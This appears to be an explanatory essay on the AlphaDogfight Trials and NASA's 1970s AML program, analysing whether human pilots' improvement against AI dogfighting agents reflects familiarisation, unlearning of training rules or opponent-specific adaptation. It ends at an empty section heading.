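# How human pilots adapt to AI opponents over repeated simulated dogfights

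## The simulated dogfight and its terms

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a simulated air combat competition between artificial-intelligence programs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran them in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams had less than a year to produce a program, or agent, that could fly an F-16 fighter in one-on-one combat at close range. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won. On 20 August 2020 its agent won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, as DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports.

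The rules barred the agent, but not the pilot, from learning between fights. According to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*, the pilot's learning showed in the fifth and last fight, when Banger tried a different tactic and took the combat down to the minimum altitude. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own account, records that Banger survived the opening passes only in that fight, which the agent still won.

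Banger lost four times quickly and then lasted longer, which may have been due to either of two kinds of learning. One is familiarisation, in which Banger got used to the headset, the controls and the scoring. That would have helped against any opponent. The other is opponent-specific adaptation, in which Banger noticed a habit of this particular agent and began to work around it, a gain that would vanish with a change of opponent. Both could produce similar scores, so telling them apart requires knowing how such a fight runs, what kind of agent Banger faced and how the simulator kept score.

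### Close combat between two aircraft

A dogfight is combat between aircraft near enough for the pilots to see each other. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes pilots using basic fighter maneuvers (BFM) to get behind the enemy. BFM are the standard turns and positioning that every fighter pilot learns for one-on-one close combat. According to a 2009 U.S. Air Force training manual, students should not think of them as a fixed repertoire. The pilot combines rolls and turns as the other aircraft moves, to reach a firing position, deny one to the opponent or spoil a shot.

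The tail matters because a fighter's gun points forward, so an aircraft behind its opponent can shoot without being shot at. Pilots call the region some way behind the defender the control zone if the attacker can answer any defensive move from there and stay in place. An aircraft loses speed getting there, since a hard turn brings the nose round quickly but leaves the aircraft slower and less able to turn afterwards. The manual describes this as a choice between keeping energy and using it to gain nose position, and much of a pilot's skill lies in knowing when to use it. A pilot who uses it all on an early shot and misses is at a disadvantage.

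Training fights begin from set positions. In an offensive start, the pilot begins behind the opponent. The manual's exercises place the pilot 6,000 or 3,000 feet away and 30 to 40 degrees off the opponent's tail. In a defensive start, the positions are reversed. In a neutral start, neither side has an advantage, and the two usually fly towards each other. The moment they pass is called the merge. Before the merge, each pilot looks for turning room, which is sideways or vertical distance from the other's flight path, because a pilot with room can begin the turn early and come out of the pass already partly behind the opponent. When both pilots try this, their efforts tend to cancel out and they pass close together. All five of Banger's fights had neutral starts, at varying altitudes.

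The hard deck is a minimum altitude that stands in for the ground. In the AlphaDogfight simulator it was 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that went below it lost the engagement (one simulated fight, from the starting positions to a kill, a crash or the time limit). The hard deck also limits how pilots can maneuver above it. Defenders often turn downhill because gravity helps them keep their speed, but near the floor they run out of room to do this. The manual has students hold the nose no more than 10 degrees below the horizon for every 1,000 feet of altitude above the floor. It also describes a merge at low altitude in which the higher aircraft has less than a full turning circle beneath it. The lower pilot can pull up into the space between them, but the higher pilot cannot dive through it without hitting the ground. A pilot can therefore use the floor to win without firing, if the opponent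 dives and misjudges the pull-out.

### What the agent was

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into control inputs. For an AlphaDogfight agent, these were settings of the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. Heron's policy came from reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent acts, the simulator returns the new situation and a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The simulator ran much faster than real time, which made billions of practice fights possible.

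The natural reward in a dogfight is damage to the opponent, but an untrained agent almost never does any. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, such as for getting behind the opponent or pointing near it, or they start the agent on easier tasks. DeMay and colleagues note that the added rewards can encourage unintended behaviour, and that they restrict the search for better policies because the designer has already specified part of the solution.

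The agent also needs an opponent to train against. In self-play, it fights current and earlier copies of itself. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which built the simulator, produced its own practice opponents this way. Its software stored past versions with their parameters fixed. The newest version trained against these, facing the stronger ones more often. Once it won a large enough share of its games, the software added a copy of it to the store and training began on the next version. This process involves no human flying. Heron extended the idea by training its agent against a league of 102 different agents.

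A frozen policy is one whose parameters stay fixed after training. It still reacts to the opponent's moves many times a second, but it can't learn from one fight to the next. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent that Lockheed Martin entered. Its policy received the positions, speeds and attitudes of both aircraft, plus the changes in some of these quantities over the previous ten steps, which is a fifth of a second at 50 steps a second. None of these inputs records an earlier engagement, so the agent begins a fifth fight against the same pilot with no more information about that pilot than it had at the start of the first.

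An agent with fixed parameters can still fight differently each time. Its policy may assign probabilities to several actions and sample from them, and small differences grow quickly in a fight between two fast aircraft. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks in identical scenarios on two types of graphics processor and found that the outputs differed by about one part in a million. Compounded 50 times a second, this difference was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss, and they had to round the agent's inputs and outputs to eliminate it. If a rounding error can reverse a result, a fifth fight that lasts longer than the first four is weak evidence that the pilot had adapted, even when the opponent's parameters don't change.

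### The simulator

AlphaDogfight simulated its aircraft with JSBSim, open-source software that computes an aircraft's motion from the forces on it. The laboratory used JSBSim's F-16 model for both sides, so neither had a better aircraft. An engagement lasted at most 300 seconds of simulated time and was a draw if both aircraft were still flying at the end.

Each agent received the position, velocity, attitude and remaining health of both aircraft without sensor noise, which game theorists would call perfect information. The agents therefore never lost sight of an opponent, which the U.S. Air Force manual warns pilots against in its first axiom of BFM, "Lose Sight, Lose the Fight".

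Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. The display's designers meant it to match the information the agent had. It showed health bars, range, closure rate and the opponent's relative altitude. An icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, and the picture flashed red while the pilot was taking damage. Banger felt none of the acceleration of real hard turns, which spared the pilot physical strain but also removed a sensation pilots are used to. Pilots need time to learn an unfamiliar display, and any improvement that comes from reading it better is familiarisation with the display.

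Each aircraft had an invisible cone projecting from its nose, called the weapons engagement zone, instead of a gun. The simulator reduced the opponent's health whenever it was inside the cone, so the agents never had to learn when to fire. Pope and colleagues give the cone an aperture of 2 degrees, while Aviation Week describes a 1-degree cone. Both figures describe the same shape. The Lockheed team's own reward for a shot switches off when the opponent is more than 1 degree from the line of the nose, which makes the cone 2 degrees from edge to edge.

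### What one head-on pass could do

Damage depended on distance. For an opponent inside the cone at a distance of $d$ feet, the health lost per second was

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \qquad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000,$$

and zero at any other distance. The following table gives the rate at several distances, with the width of a 2-degree cone at each.

| Distance (ft) | Damage per second | Width of the cone (ft) |
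|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 105 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 70 |
| 1,500 | 0.6 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 35 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 17 |

Shots do the most damage at close range, where the cone is narrowest and aim must be most precise. At 1,500 feet, half a second on target does 0.3 damage to the opponent.

If two aircraft begin from a neutral start and fly straight at each other, closing at 1,500 feet per second (about 440 knots each), they cross the 2,500 feet between the outer and inner edges of the zone in 1.67 seconds. The damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over that time, averaging 0.5, so an agent with perfect aim does about 0.83 of damage in a single pass. Damage in a pass with perfect aim equals 1,250 divided by the closing speed in feet per second, so slower passes do more.

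Pope and colleagues never state how much health an aircraft starts with, so it is unclear how large a loss of 0.83 is. The most likely starting value is 1. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) uses that value in a later simulator, where it is enough to survive one second of constant damage. The Lockheed team's report that some training engagements ended a single step after the first hit fits less well, because an aircraft with a health of 1 should last at least 50 steps even at the highest damage rate. Some of those training fights began at low altitude, so the hard deck may have ended them. Assuming a starting health of 1, one perfect pass at 1,500 feet per second leaves the opponent with a sixth of its health, and one at 1,250 feet per second or slower leaves it with none.

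The fights between agents suggest that the scale is about right. Heron beat Lockheed's agent in the final by 16 kills to 4, and Pope and colleagues report that in most cases their agent did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, while the winner had only a little health left. Two aircraft pointing at each other from the same distance do damage at the same rate, so the one that stays on target a fraction of a second longer wins. Lockheed's agent tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass. In the worked example, an aircraft covers the distance from 800 to 500 feet in a fifth of a second and does 0.19 of damage in that time, nearly a quarter of the damage from the whole pass. The team suspects that the habit came from training, where they had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. Losing 0.83 out of 10 in a pass matters little, so it makes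 sense to prepare for the next one. In the final, the agent often did not survive to make another pass, and it could not adjust because its policy was frozen. When it did survive the first exchange, it could generally gain and keep the better position.

The cone is a design choice, and other simulations use different rules. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper that also builds on JSBSim, uses a zone 3.5 kilometres long and 8 degrees wide. An aircraft inside it has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each hundredth-of-a-second step, or 96% over two steps, so there is almost no partial damage. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) gives its simulated F-16 short-range missiles and countermeasures as well as a gun. A tactic that works under one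 of these scoring rules may be useless under another, regardless of the opponent.

The AlphaDogfight rules also rewarded head-on gun attacks, which military pilots learn not to make. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) requires aircraft in air-to-air training to stay at least 500 feet apart in most cases and sets a floor of 5,000 feet above the ground for unrestricted maneuvering. Pilots must also stop any gun attack from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail once the range is below 9,000 feet. A head-on attack is at 180 degrees, and the simulator's cone reached only 3,000 feet, so every nose-to-nose shot in AlphaDogfight would have broken the training rules. U.S. Navy training rules forbid head-on gun attacks outright. Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, told Aviation Week that such rules build habits the agent could exploit. Losing those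 habits over five fights would have made Banger a better opponent for any AlphaDogfight agent, including ones Banger had never fought.

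## The five fights of the AlphaDogfight final

The match of 20 August 2020 closed a three-day public event. It followed two semi-finals and a final between the agents of Heron and Lockheed Martin (Trevithick, 2020, *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*). The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, counted 213 kills against other programs and 16 deaths for Heron's agent, call sign Falco. The Center also reported that Banger had watched the earlier fights, and so could have learned something about Falco before the first of their five.

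Banger flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had recently graduated from the Air Force's selective F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Justin Mock, one of the broadcast's two commentators, expected a very close match, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).

### The first four fights

Falco's tactic was to turn hard towards its opponent from the start and shoot while the two aircraft were closing. Banger answered with the turns and positioning that F-16 pilots learn. DeMay and colleagues describe the result as quick kills at the merge. Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* also reports that the first four losses came in quick succession, but describes Falco wearing Banger's aircraft down over a series of looping merges.

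These descriptions are compatible. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the Lockheed team, gives an aircraft's starting health as 1.0, the value assumed in the worked example of a head-on pass. One such pass leaves an aircraft with little health, and a brief second exchange destroys it. The second exchange can follow quickly. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) reports speeds above 500 miles per hour and turns at 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). At those values, an aircraft in a level turn reverses direction in about eight seconds.

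Pressman also writes that Banger tried to duck out of the way of Falco's head-on attacks, and that Falco got behind him more easily than a human pilot could have. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds.

Only Falco scored hits. The Center for Public Integrity wrote that Banger never fired a shot, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* that Banger failed to hit Falco's aircraft. The simulator had no trigger, so both accounts mean that Falco was never inside Banger's cone at a range where it did damage. The times of Falco's hits are harder to establish, because the broadcast showed each aircraft's health beside a simulation clock but the reporters who watched it did not write the readings down.

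### What the training rules cost Banger

Banger had learned to fight under the Air Force's 500-foot and 135-degree training rules, which exist to prevent collisions. Keeping a distance also matters in combat, according to the Center for Public Integrity, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft from too close may fly into the debris and lose an engine. Falco had no such habits, and in earlier fights it sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent.

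A rough calculation shows how expensive the 500-foot habit was under AlphaDogfight scoring. Suppose a pilot flies head-on at an opponent that holds its course, with the two closing at 1,500 feet per second, and wants to miss it by 500 feet. A 9 g pull accelerates the aircraft sideways at about 290 feet per second squared, so moving 500 feet takes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 500}{290}} \approx 1.86 \text{ seconds.}$$

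The gap closes by about 2,800 feet in that time, so the pilot must break off almost as soon as the opponent comes within the cone's 3,000-foot range, after doing less than 0.01 of damage. An opponent that keeps aiming at the pilot until they are 500 feet apart can do 0.83. A pilot who also follows the 135-degree rule takes no head-on shots.

Banger admitted to Aviation Week that flying where a collision might follow and shooting from the front both felt uncomfortable. But habit can't be the whole explanation. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told the magazine that both aircraft routinely broke the training limits. If that included Banger's aircraft, Banger dropped some of the habits during the match and still scored nothing.

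The remaining difference was accuracy. Ben Bell, who led Falco's development, attributed Falco's accuracy to its smooth control. Falco issued commands about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to issue 50, and it had to predict its own path three seconds ahead to hold a target in the cone. In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) cites a fighter pilot who considered split-second shots like Falco's almost impossible for humans. Bell also told Sandboxx News that Falco would enter a neutral merge if it had a 51% chance of a kill. Its chances must have been much better against a pilot who could not hit back.

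Five fights may be enough for a human pilot to drop a habit, but a human can't learn to aim as well as Falco in that time. That would explain why Banger got better at staying out of Falco's cone but never managed to use his own.

### The fifth fight

With the score at 4–0, Banger announced a change of approach. "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life," the pilot said, according to The Next Web. The new plan was to close the distance and press inside Falco's turn, or else stay out of the area in front of its nose. Closing the distance makes sense in this simulator because it takes away the room Falco would use to bring its nose round, and the cone does no damage inside 500 feet.

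Accounts of what Banger did next vary. DeMay and colleagues describe aggressive out-of-plane maneuvering that drew out the fight. Sandboxx News reports that Banger swept away from Falco and used high-g turns to create separation. The Next Web reports that Banger pulled as much as 9 g and descended to 13,000 feet to drag Falco towards the ground, and that Falco was briefly unable to point its gun low enough to shoot. Aviation Week reports that Banger took the fight down to the hard deck.

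A steep downward turn by Banger could account for most of this. An aircraft in a steady turn flies a circle that lies in a single plane. If Banger turned steeply downwards while Falco was turning closer to level, Falco had to roll and pull into a new plane before its narrow cone could touch Banger's aircraft. Meanwhile the distance between them could grow, and the cone has no effect beyond 3,000 feet. The added distance fits poorly with Banger's plan to get closer, but it fits the alternative of staying away from Falco's nose.

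The altitudes are harder to reconcile. An aircraft at 13,000 feet was still 12,000 feet above the hard deck. The Air Force manual's rule for diving near the floor allows a pilot 9,000 feet above it to point straight down, so the hard deck limited neither aircraft at that height. Either the fight went on much lower than The Next Web describes, or Banger was heading for the hard deck and never got near it.

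How low the fight went matters because the attempt to use the floor is the best candidate in the match for adaptation to a specific opponent. Bell told Aviation Week that Banger was trying to exploit the agents' tendency to crash, which Heron had worked to remove before the final. But this is a developer's interpretation of a pilot's intention. In the remarks The Next Web quotes from just before the fight, Banger talks about Falco's nose and the first turn but doesn't mention the floor.

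Even if Bell was right, Banger may not have learned about the weakness from Falco. One of the four finalists crashed three times that day, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and Banger had been watching. He may have drawn Falco towards the ground because he expected programs in general to fly badly there. He may also have been using a tactic that pilots use against each other.

Falco was behind Banger again within seconds. The lead commentator, Christopher DeMay, who later became first author of the organisers' account, said the range was just under 3,000 feet, then announced the kill. Damage accumulates slowly at that distance. At 2,500 feet, an aircraft loses 0.2 of its health per second, so an undamaged one would last five seconds. Unless Falco closed in quickly, Banger's aircraft had probably already been damaged.

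Banger's hard turns also depended on the simulator. Sandboxx News points out that the repeated 9 g maneuvers of the last fight would have been very hard on a pilot's body in a real aircraft, but a pilot in a simulator feels none of that strain. A pilot who learns this can use it against any opponent in the simulator, but relying on it in a real aircraft would be a mistake.

### How long the fights lasted

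The organisers and the reporters who covered the match don't give separate times for the five fights, though these could be read from the on-screen clock in the recording DARPA links to. The written accounts contain only two figures. Aviation Week reports that the match was over in just 10 minutes. Pressman writes that Falco won all five rounds in under two minutes, which could mean each round or all five together.

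If each of the five fights lasted just under two minutes, they would fill the 10 minutes with almost no pauses. If the two minutes were the total, the fights averaged less than 24 seconds and talk between rounds took up most of the match. The two minutes were probably the total, because Banger gave interviews between rounds and the kills at the merge were quick. In that case, a fight that lasted "noticeably longer" might have lasted only half a minute more.

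The accounts also differ on how the match changed from fight to fight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in the week of the match that Banger survived longer in each successive round, first following the basic rules and then trying to learn the algorithm's methods. DeMay and colleagues (2022) write that only the last fight got past the early merges. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Banger used evasive maneuvers against Falco's attacks and avoided a quick death.

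The fights could have lengthened steadily and still jumped in length at the end. For example, the first four could have lasted 10, 12, 15 and 17 seconds (invented numbers), each ending within a merge or two, and the fifth much longer. But the evidence for the jump is better. DeMay, whose laboratory ran the simulator, commentated on the fights live. Sandboxx News also describes four quick losses and a drawn-out fifth fight, and Banger announced the change of tactics just before it happened. The only evidence for the steady rise is one sentence in one magazine, which gives no timings. The Center's version is hard to reconcile with four quick kills unless it describes mainly the last fight.

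A jump in performance after an announced change of plan suggests that the plan made the difference, because people getting used to a headset and controls usually improve a little each time. But the plan was not necessarily specific to Falco. Staying out of the space in front of an opponent's nose is sound advice against any agent that shoots accurately from head-on, and Lockheed Martin's agent also did this.

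### Lockheed Martin's match against a pilot

The top four teams each had the chance to fight a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course over five engagements. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent won 5–0 and was one of four agents to win its match. They do not name the pilot, who may have been Banger. The agent took aggressive shots head-on and from the side, and exploited mistakes that let it into the control zone behind the pilot's aircraft.

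The team reported no adaptation or change of tactics by the pilot, and its paper does not describe the individual fights or give their durations. These omissions are weak evidence that the pilot did not adapt, since the paper is about how to build the agent and mentions the pilot in only a few sentences.

The result still helps in interpreting Banger's losses. Lockheed's agent was less willing than Falco to press an attack at close range, and against Falco its average shot came from farther away and did less damage. It still won every fight against an expert human, so Falco's willingness to risk a collision was not needed to beat a pilot in this simulator. Both agents had complete information about the two aircraft and very precise control.

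Pope and colleagues do not give the order of these matches, which would matter a great deal if Banger flew more than one. A pilot who faced Falco after five or ten fights against other agents would already know the headset and the scoring, so familiarisation would be a poorer explanation for the last fight.

Scharre gives the score between the AI and the human pilot as 15–0, without explanation, while DARPA, DeMay and colleagues, and the reporters who covered the broadcast all give the score of Falco's match as 5–0. The difference may also be related to the extra matches. Three matches of five fights would total 15, but four would total 20.

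### What five losses can establish

Suppose that Banger had the same chance $p$ of winning each fight and that the fights were independent. The chance of losing all five is then $(1-p)^5$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45.$$

A pilot who wins 45% of such fights in the long run would still lose five in a row about one time in twenty. That 45% is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the pilot's win rate, so the five losses are consistent with a nearly even contest.

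Adding the other matches narrows the range, if one is willing to assume that a pilot had the same chance against every agent.

| Fights lost in a row | Where the number comes from | Highest win chance compatible at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Banger against Falco | 45% |
| 10 | With Lockheed Martin's match added | 26% |
| 15 | The score given by Scharre | 18% |
| 20 | Four agents, if each won 5–0 | 14% |

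Other programs also lost to Falco regularly. It had 213 kills and 16 deaths, so an average computer opponent had about a 7% chance of beating it in a fight and would lose five straight 70% of the time. Lockheed's agent won 4 of 20 fights in the final, and at that rate it would lose five straight about a third of the time. The score alone is therefore not enough to rank Banger below either of them. The damage tentatively supports that ranking, because Lockheed's agent usually left Falco with little health even when it lost, while Banger never damaged it.

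The calculation also assumes that Banger's chance of winning stayed the same, but adaptation would have changed it. If Banger changed his approach after the fourth fight, only the fifth tested the new one. By the same 95% standard, a single loss is compatible with a win chance of up to 95%, so the score gives almost no information about how good he was after adapting.

If the order of the fights made no difference to how long they lasted, the last of the five would be the longest one time in five. The durations would rise strictly from first to last only one time in 120, because there are 120 ways to order five fights and only one is strictly rising. The disagreement between Air & Space Forces Magazine and DeMay and colleagues is therefore worth settling. A confirmed steady rise would be fairly strong evidence that something changed with practice, and much stronger evidence than a long last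 fight alone.

Because Banger said beforehand that the last fight would be different, its length was a fair test of a stated plan, not just a pattern that people noticed and explained afterwards. That strengthens the evidence a little, but a result with a one-in-five chance of occurring anyway can multiply the odds in favour of an order effect by five at most. Someone who thought the effect as likely as not would end up at most about 83% confident. An "order effect" could also be anything that changed over the match, including the pilot's comfort with the headset.

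It also covers the starting conditions, because the five fights began at different altitudes, which DeMay and colleagues do not list. Banger descended to 13,000 feet in the last fight and so had altitude to trade for speed, which lets an aircraft keep turning hard for longer. If the earlier fights started lower, Banger might have lasted longer in the fifth without having learned anything. If each fight started higher than the one before, the altitudes alone could even produce a steady rise in how long Banger lasted.

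The cockpit is a further complication, because the organisers do not report how long Banger practised with it before the match, although its designers worked with current and former pilots on what to display and how. In remarks that The Next Web quotes, Javorsek also said that the agent might have been exploiting some artifact of the simulation, and that there were "some peculiar behaviors in the engagement". A pilot who learned to cope with such an artifact would have learned about the simulator, and the lesson would carry over to any other agent that exploited the same artifact.

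A match between one pilot and one agent isn't enough to separate these explanations. If several pilots had flown the same five starts, some in a different order, comparing their results would have shown the effect of altitude. Testing a pilot who had practised against other agents before fighting Falco would have helped isolate the effect of the headset. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada so that other Air Force pilots could try to beat the agents. Those sessions could have supplied the missing comparison, provided that someone recorded the starting positions and times.

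## How pilots learn a computer opponent's habits

An AI opponent with a frozen policy is easier to figure out than a human one because its habits do not change, so what a pilot learns in the first fight is still true in the fifth. But the pilot has to infer those habits from how the other aircraft moves, often in less than a minute of flying, and is usually getting used to the simulator at the same time.

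### From one fight to the next

Källström, Granlund and Heintz, in *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems Using Machine Learning Agents*, describe a fighter pilot's work as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In close combat, the pilot can observe the other aircraft's position, where its nose is pointing, how hard it is turning and how fast the range is changing, but not the policy behind its movements. A pilot who has seen the aircraft climb once after the merge cannot tell whether it does so every time or only when it is slower than its opponent.

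Evidence about a habit builds up slowly. Suppose an opponent with a habit of turning right after the merge does so 80% of the time, and one without it 50%. Each right turn is then 1.6 times as likely if the opponent has the habit, so four right turns in four merges favour the habit by $1.6^4 \approx 6.6$ to 1. A pilot who initially thought the habit 10% likely should now think it about 42% likely. A fight that ends at the first merge supplies only one such observation, so a pilot who keeps losing quickly needs more fights to learn the habit.

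The pilot then tries a countermove. If it fails, the pilot may have misjudged the opponent or flown the move badly. If it works, the pilot may still not know why. In the last fight, Banger combined a descent with hard turns, and either could have delayed the kill.

A debrief, the review after a training session, can show a pilot where a fight began to go wrong. From the cockpit, the pilot could easily blame the last turn instead. *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) reconstructs a simulated 1973 fight in which a computer-controlled F-4 beat one flown by a NASA engineer. After 38 seconds, the computer's aircraft was 1,700 feet behind the engineer's. The reconstruction traces this to a moment 19 seconds earlier, when the fight still looked even. The engineer was 70 knots faster but 2,000 feet lower, and the computer's aircraft used its height to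 drop in behind.

A replay shows what an opponent did but not why. The pilots Källström and colleagues surveyed also wanted explanations, such as why an opponent fired a missile at a particular moment. An instructor can find that reason in a script or a list of rules, but not easily in a neural network, so pilots facing a trained agent have to compare several replays and look for what similar moments have in common.

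### Three kinds of improvement

Pilots can improve through familiarisation, adaptation to a specific opponent, or unlearning training rules. Banger may have unlearned such rules when he flew closer to Falco than they allow. How well a pilot then does against a new opponent should depend on which of the three caused the improvement.

| Kind of improvement | What the pilot learns | Effect of a new opponent |
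|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation | To read the display, handle the simulated aircraft and understand the scoring | The gain remains |
| Unlearning of training rules | To take head-on shots and risk collisions that the rules forbid | The gain remains while the scoring rewards such moves |
| Opponent-specific adaptation | One opponent's habits and how to counter them | The gain disappears, and the old countermove may do harm |

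Suppose a pilot's average survival time rises from 20 to 50 seconds over a series of fights, then falls to 40 against a new opponent. If the two opponents are equally hard to survive against, 10 of the 30 seconds gained came from learning the first opponent's habits. To check that they are equally hard, an experiment that switches opponents needs a second group of pilots who fight the new opponent first.

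The remaining 20 seconds could come from familiarisation or unlearning. Changing the scoring would help separate the two. If the simulator stopped counting head-on shots, a pilot's new willingness to take them would become useless, but practice with the headset would still help.

The new opponent also has to differ enough from the original one. Two agents trained in the same simulator may share a weakness, such as flying badly near the ground. A pilot who learned to exploit it would do well against both, and the gain would look like familiarisation until the pilot faced a human opponent.

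### NASA's unchanging opponent

In 1973 the engineer fought the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (AML), a program that NASA's Langley Research Center had commissioned from the company Decision Science. Pilots fought it in a simulator made of two 40-foot spheres, each with a cockpit and projected images of the sky, the ground and the other aircraft. NASA wanted an "invariant opponent" so that differences between pilots would interfere less with its studies of aircraft. "Adaptive" refers to the program's ability to handle different aircraft, not to learning between fights.

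AML chose maneuvers by predicting their results. It fitted a curve through the opponent's last three positions, typically one second apart, and extended it two to four seconds ahead. It then calculated where each of several trial maneuvers would put its own aircraft. The 1973 version scored each result on 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent would be in front and whether either aircraft could fire. Each "yes" was favourable and usually counted for one point, and AML flew the maneuver with the highest total.

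These rules left openings for a pilot who worked them out. AML's forecast assumed that the opponent's acceleration would stay constant, so a sudden change could make it wrong. An aircraft in a level 4 g turn accelerates sideways at about 125 feet per second squared. If it could reverse the turn instantly, just after AML had sampled its position, the forecast for two seconds later would miss by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 250 \times 2^2 = 500 \text{ feet.}$$

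A real aircraft takes time to roll, which makes the error smaller. AML also corrected itself at its next decisions, so the pilot would have had to use the opening quickly.

The program's caution in dives was another weakness pilots could exploit. The 1973 version checked for the ground only when it made a tactical decision, so its designers had given it a wide safety margin. Burgin and colleagues report that it pulled out of dives too early, which often gave the opponent an advantage. They later made the check more frequent, but they do not say whether any pilot had learned to dive for this reason.

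McManus and Goodrich (1989), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Programming Techniques to Tactical Guidance*, describe another weakness in AML. When the opponent had a clear advantage, AML often made "kamikaze" maneuvers, giving the opponent clear shots while it moved to a better position. Pilots in the 1973 tests would have had little reason to look for this weakness, because NASA scored the tests by time spent behind the other aircraft, not by kills.

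That scoring also gave pilots no credit for head-on attacks, so unlearning the rule against them would not have helped. Any improvement is more likely to have come from familiarisation or from adapting to the specific opponent, which makes these fights more informative than Banger's in one respect.

On 14 December 1973, a Navy pilot who had flown about 150 missions over Vietnam fought AML 15 times, with both sides flying simulated F-4s. The pilot already had several hours' experience in the simulator, but Burgin and colleagues treat the first few fights as familiarisation. They list the results in order, and the two right-hand columns below show how long each side was behind its opponent and also had the opponent in front of it.

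| Fight | Length (s) | Pilot's advantage (s) | AML's advantage (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 (spin) | 0 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 27.0 (spin) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 160.0 | 7.60 | 20.50 |
| 4 | 230.0 | 16.13 | 16.93 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 0 | 10.65 |
| 6 | 94.8 | 0 | 6.48 |
| 7 | 114.4 | 0 | 82.80 |
| 8 | 40.3 (spin) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 9 | 42.9 (spin) | 0 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 5.1 (spin) | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 125.5 | 4.36 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 105.7 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
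| 13 | 135.2 | 0 | 86.20 |
| 14 | 358.0 | 8.52 | 37.90 |
| 15 | 310.7 | 6.76 | 5.56 |

If the winner of each fight is the side that spent more time in the advantage, AML won nine fights, the pilot won four and two were draws. The pilot's wins all came in the second half of the session, in fights 8, 11, 12 and 15. If order made no difference, the average position of four wins would be this late or later about 4% of the time. Leaving out the first three fights as familiarisation raises that chance to about 11%.

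The improvement looks even weaker when measured by the margins. The pilot won by between 0.4 and 4.2 seconds, and one of those wins ended in a spin, the loss of control that cut short five of the fights. AML won fight 13 by 86 seconds. AML had 117 seconds more advantage than the pilot over the first seven fights and 109 seconds more over the last eight. Its average lead fell from about 17 seconds per fight to 14, but much of that drop depends on one or two very lopsided fights.

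Five of the first ten fights ended with the pilot's aircraft spinning, but none of the last five did, which suggests the pilot may have been learning to avoid spins. Learning how hard one can pull without spinning is mostly familiarisation, since it helps against any opponent. It was especially useful against AML because the program's aircraft stayed perfectly controllable at very low speeds and could roll quickly in a hard turn, so a pilot who tried to match it was likely to spin. Learning to avoid slow fights with AML would be opponent-specific adaptation, but the times alone don't distinguish that from better handling.

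Five days later, AML fought the NASA engineer, who had probably flown more simulated F-4 combat at Langley than anyone else. In the 14 fights that Burgin and colleagues analysed, the engineer won three, lost ten and drew one, with no upward trend. Burgin and colleagues left out some very short fights in which the engineer's aircraft spun early, so the full record was probably worse. Someone with little left to learn about the simulator would be expected to show no improvement. The engineer's flat record and the Navy pilot's small improvement are therefore better explained by familiarisation with the simulator than by a growing ability to exploit AML, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two people, with one session each.

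Hankins (1979), in *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, evaluated two versions of NASA's program and found that both "competed extremely well" against highly trained US fighter pilots. Both versions made decisions in the same way, but one controlled a detailed model of the aircraft and the other a simple one. Testing a pilot against both could help show what the pilot has learned about the opponent, because knowledge of its decisions would carry over between versions but knowledge of how its aircraft handled might not.

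McManus and Goodrich later tested a successor to AML with a design even better suited to studying learning. The research pilot with the most time in the Langley simulator flew three fights from each of nine starting positions, 27 in all. Comparing the three attempts at each start would have removed the effect of starting position, and a pilot with so much experience had little left to learn about the simulator itself. But McManus and Goodrich were evaluating the program and give only a combined result. The program killed the pilot 0.83 times for every time the pilot killed it, from starts that favoured the pilot.

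### When trainees outgrow an opponent

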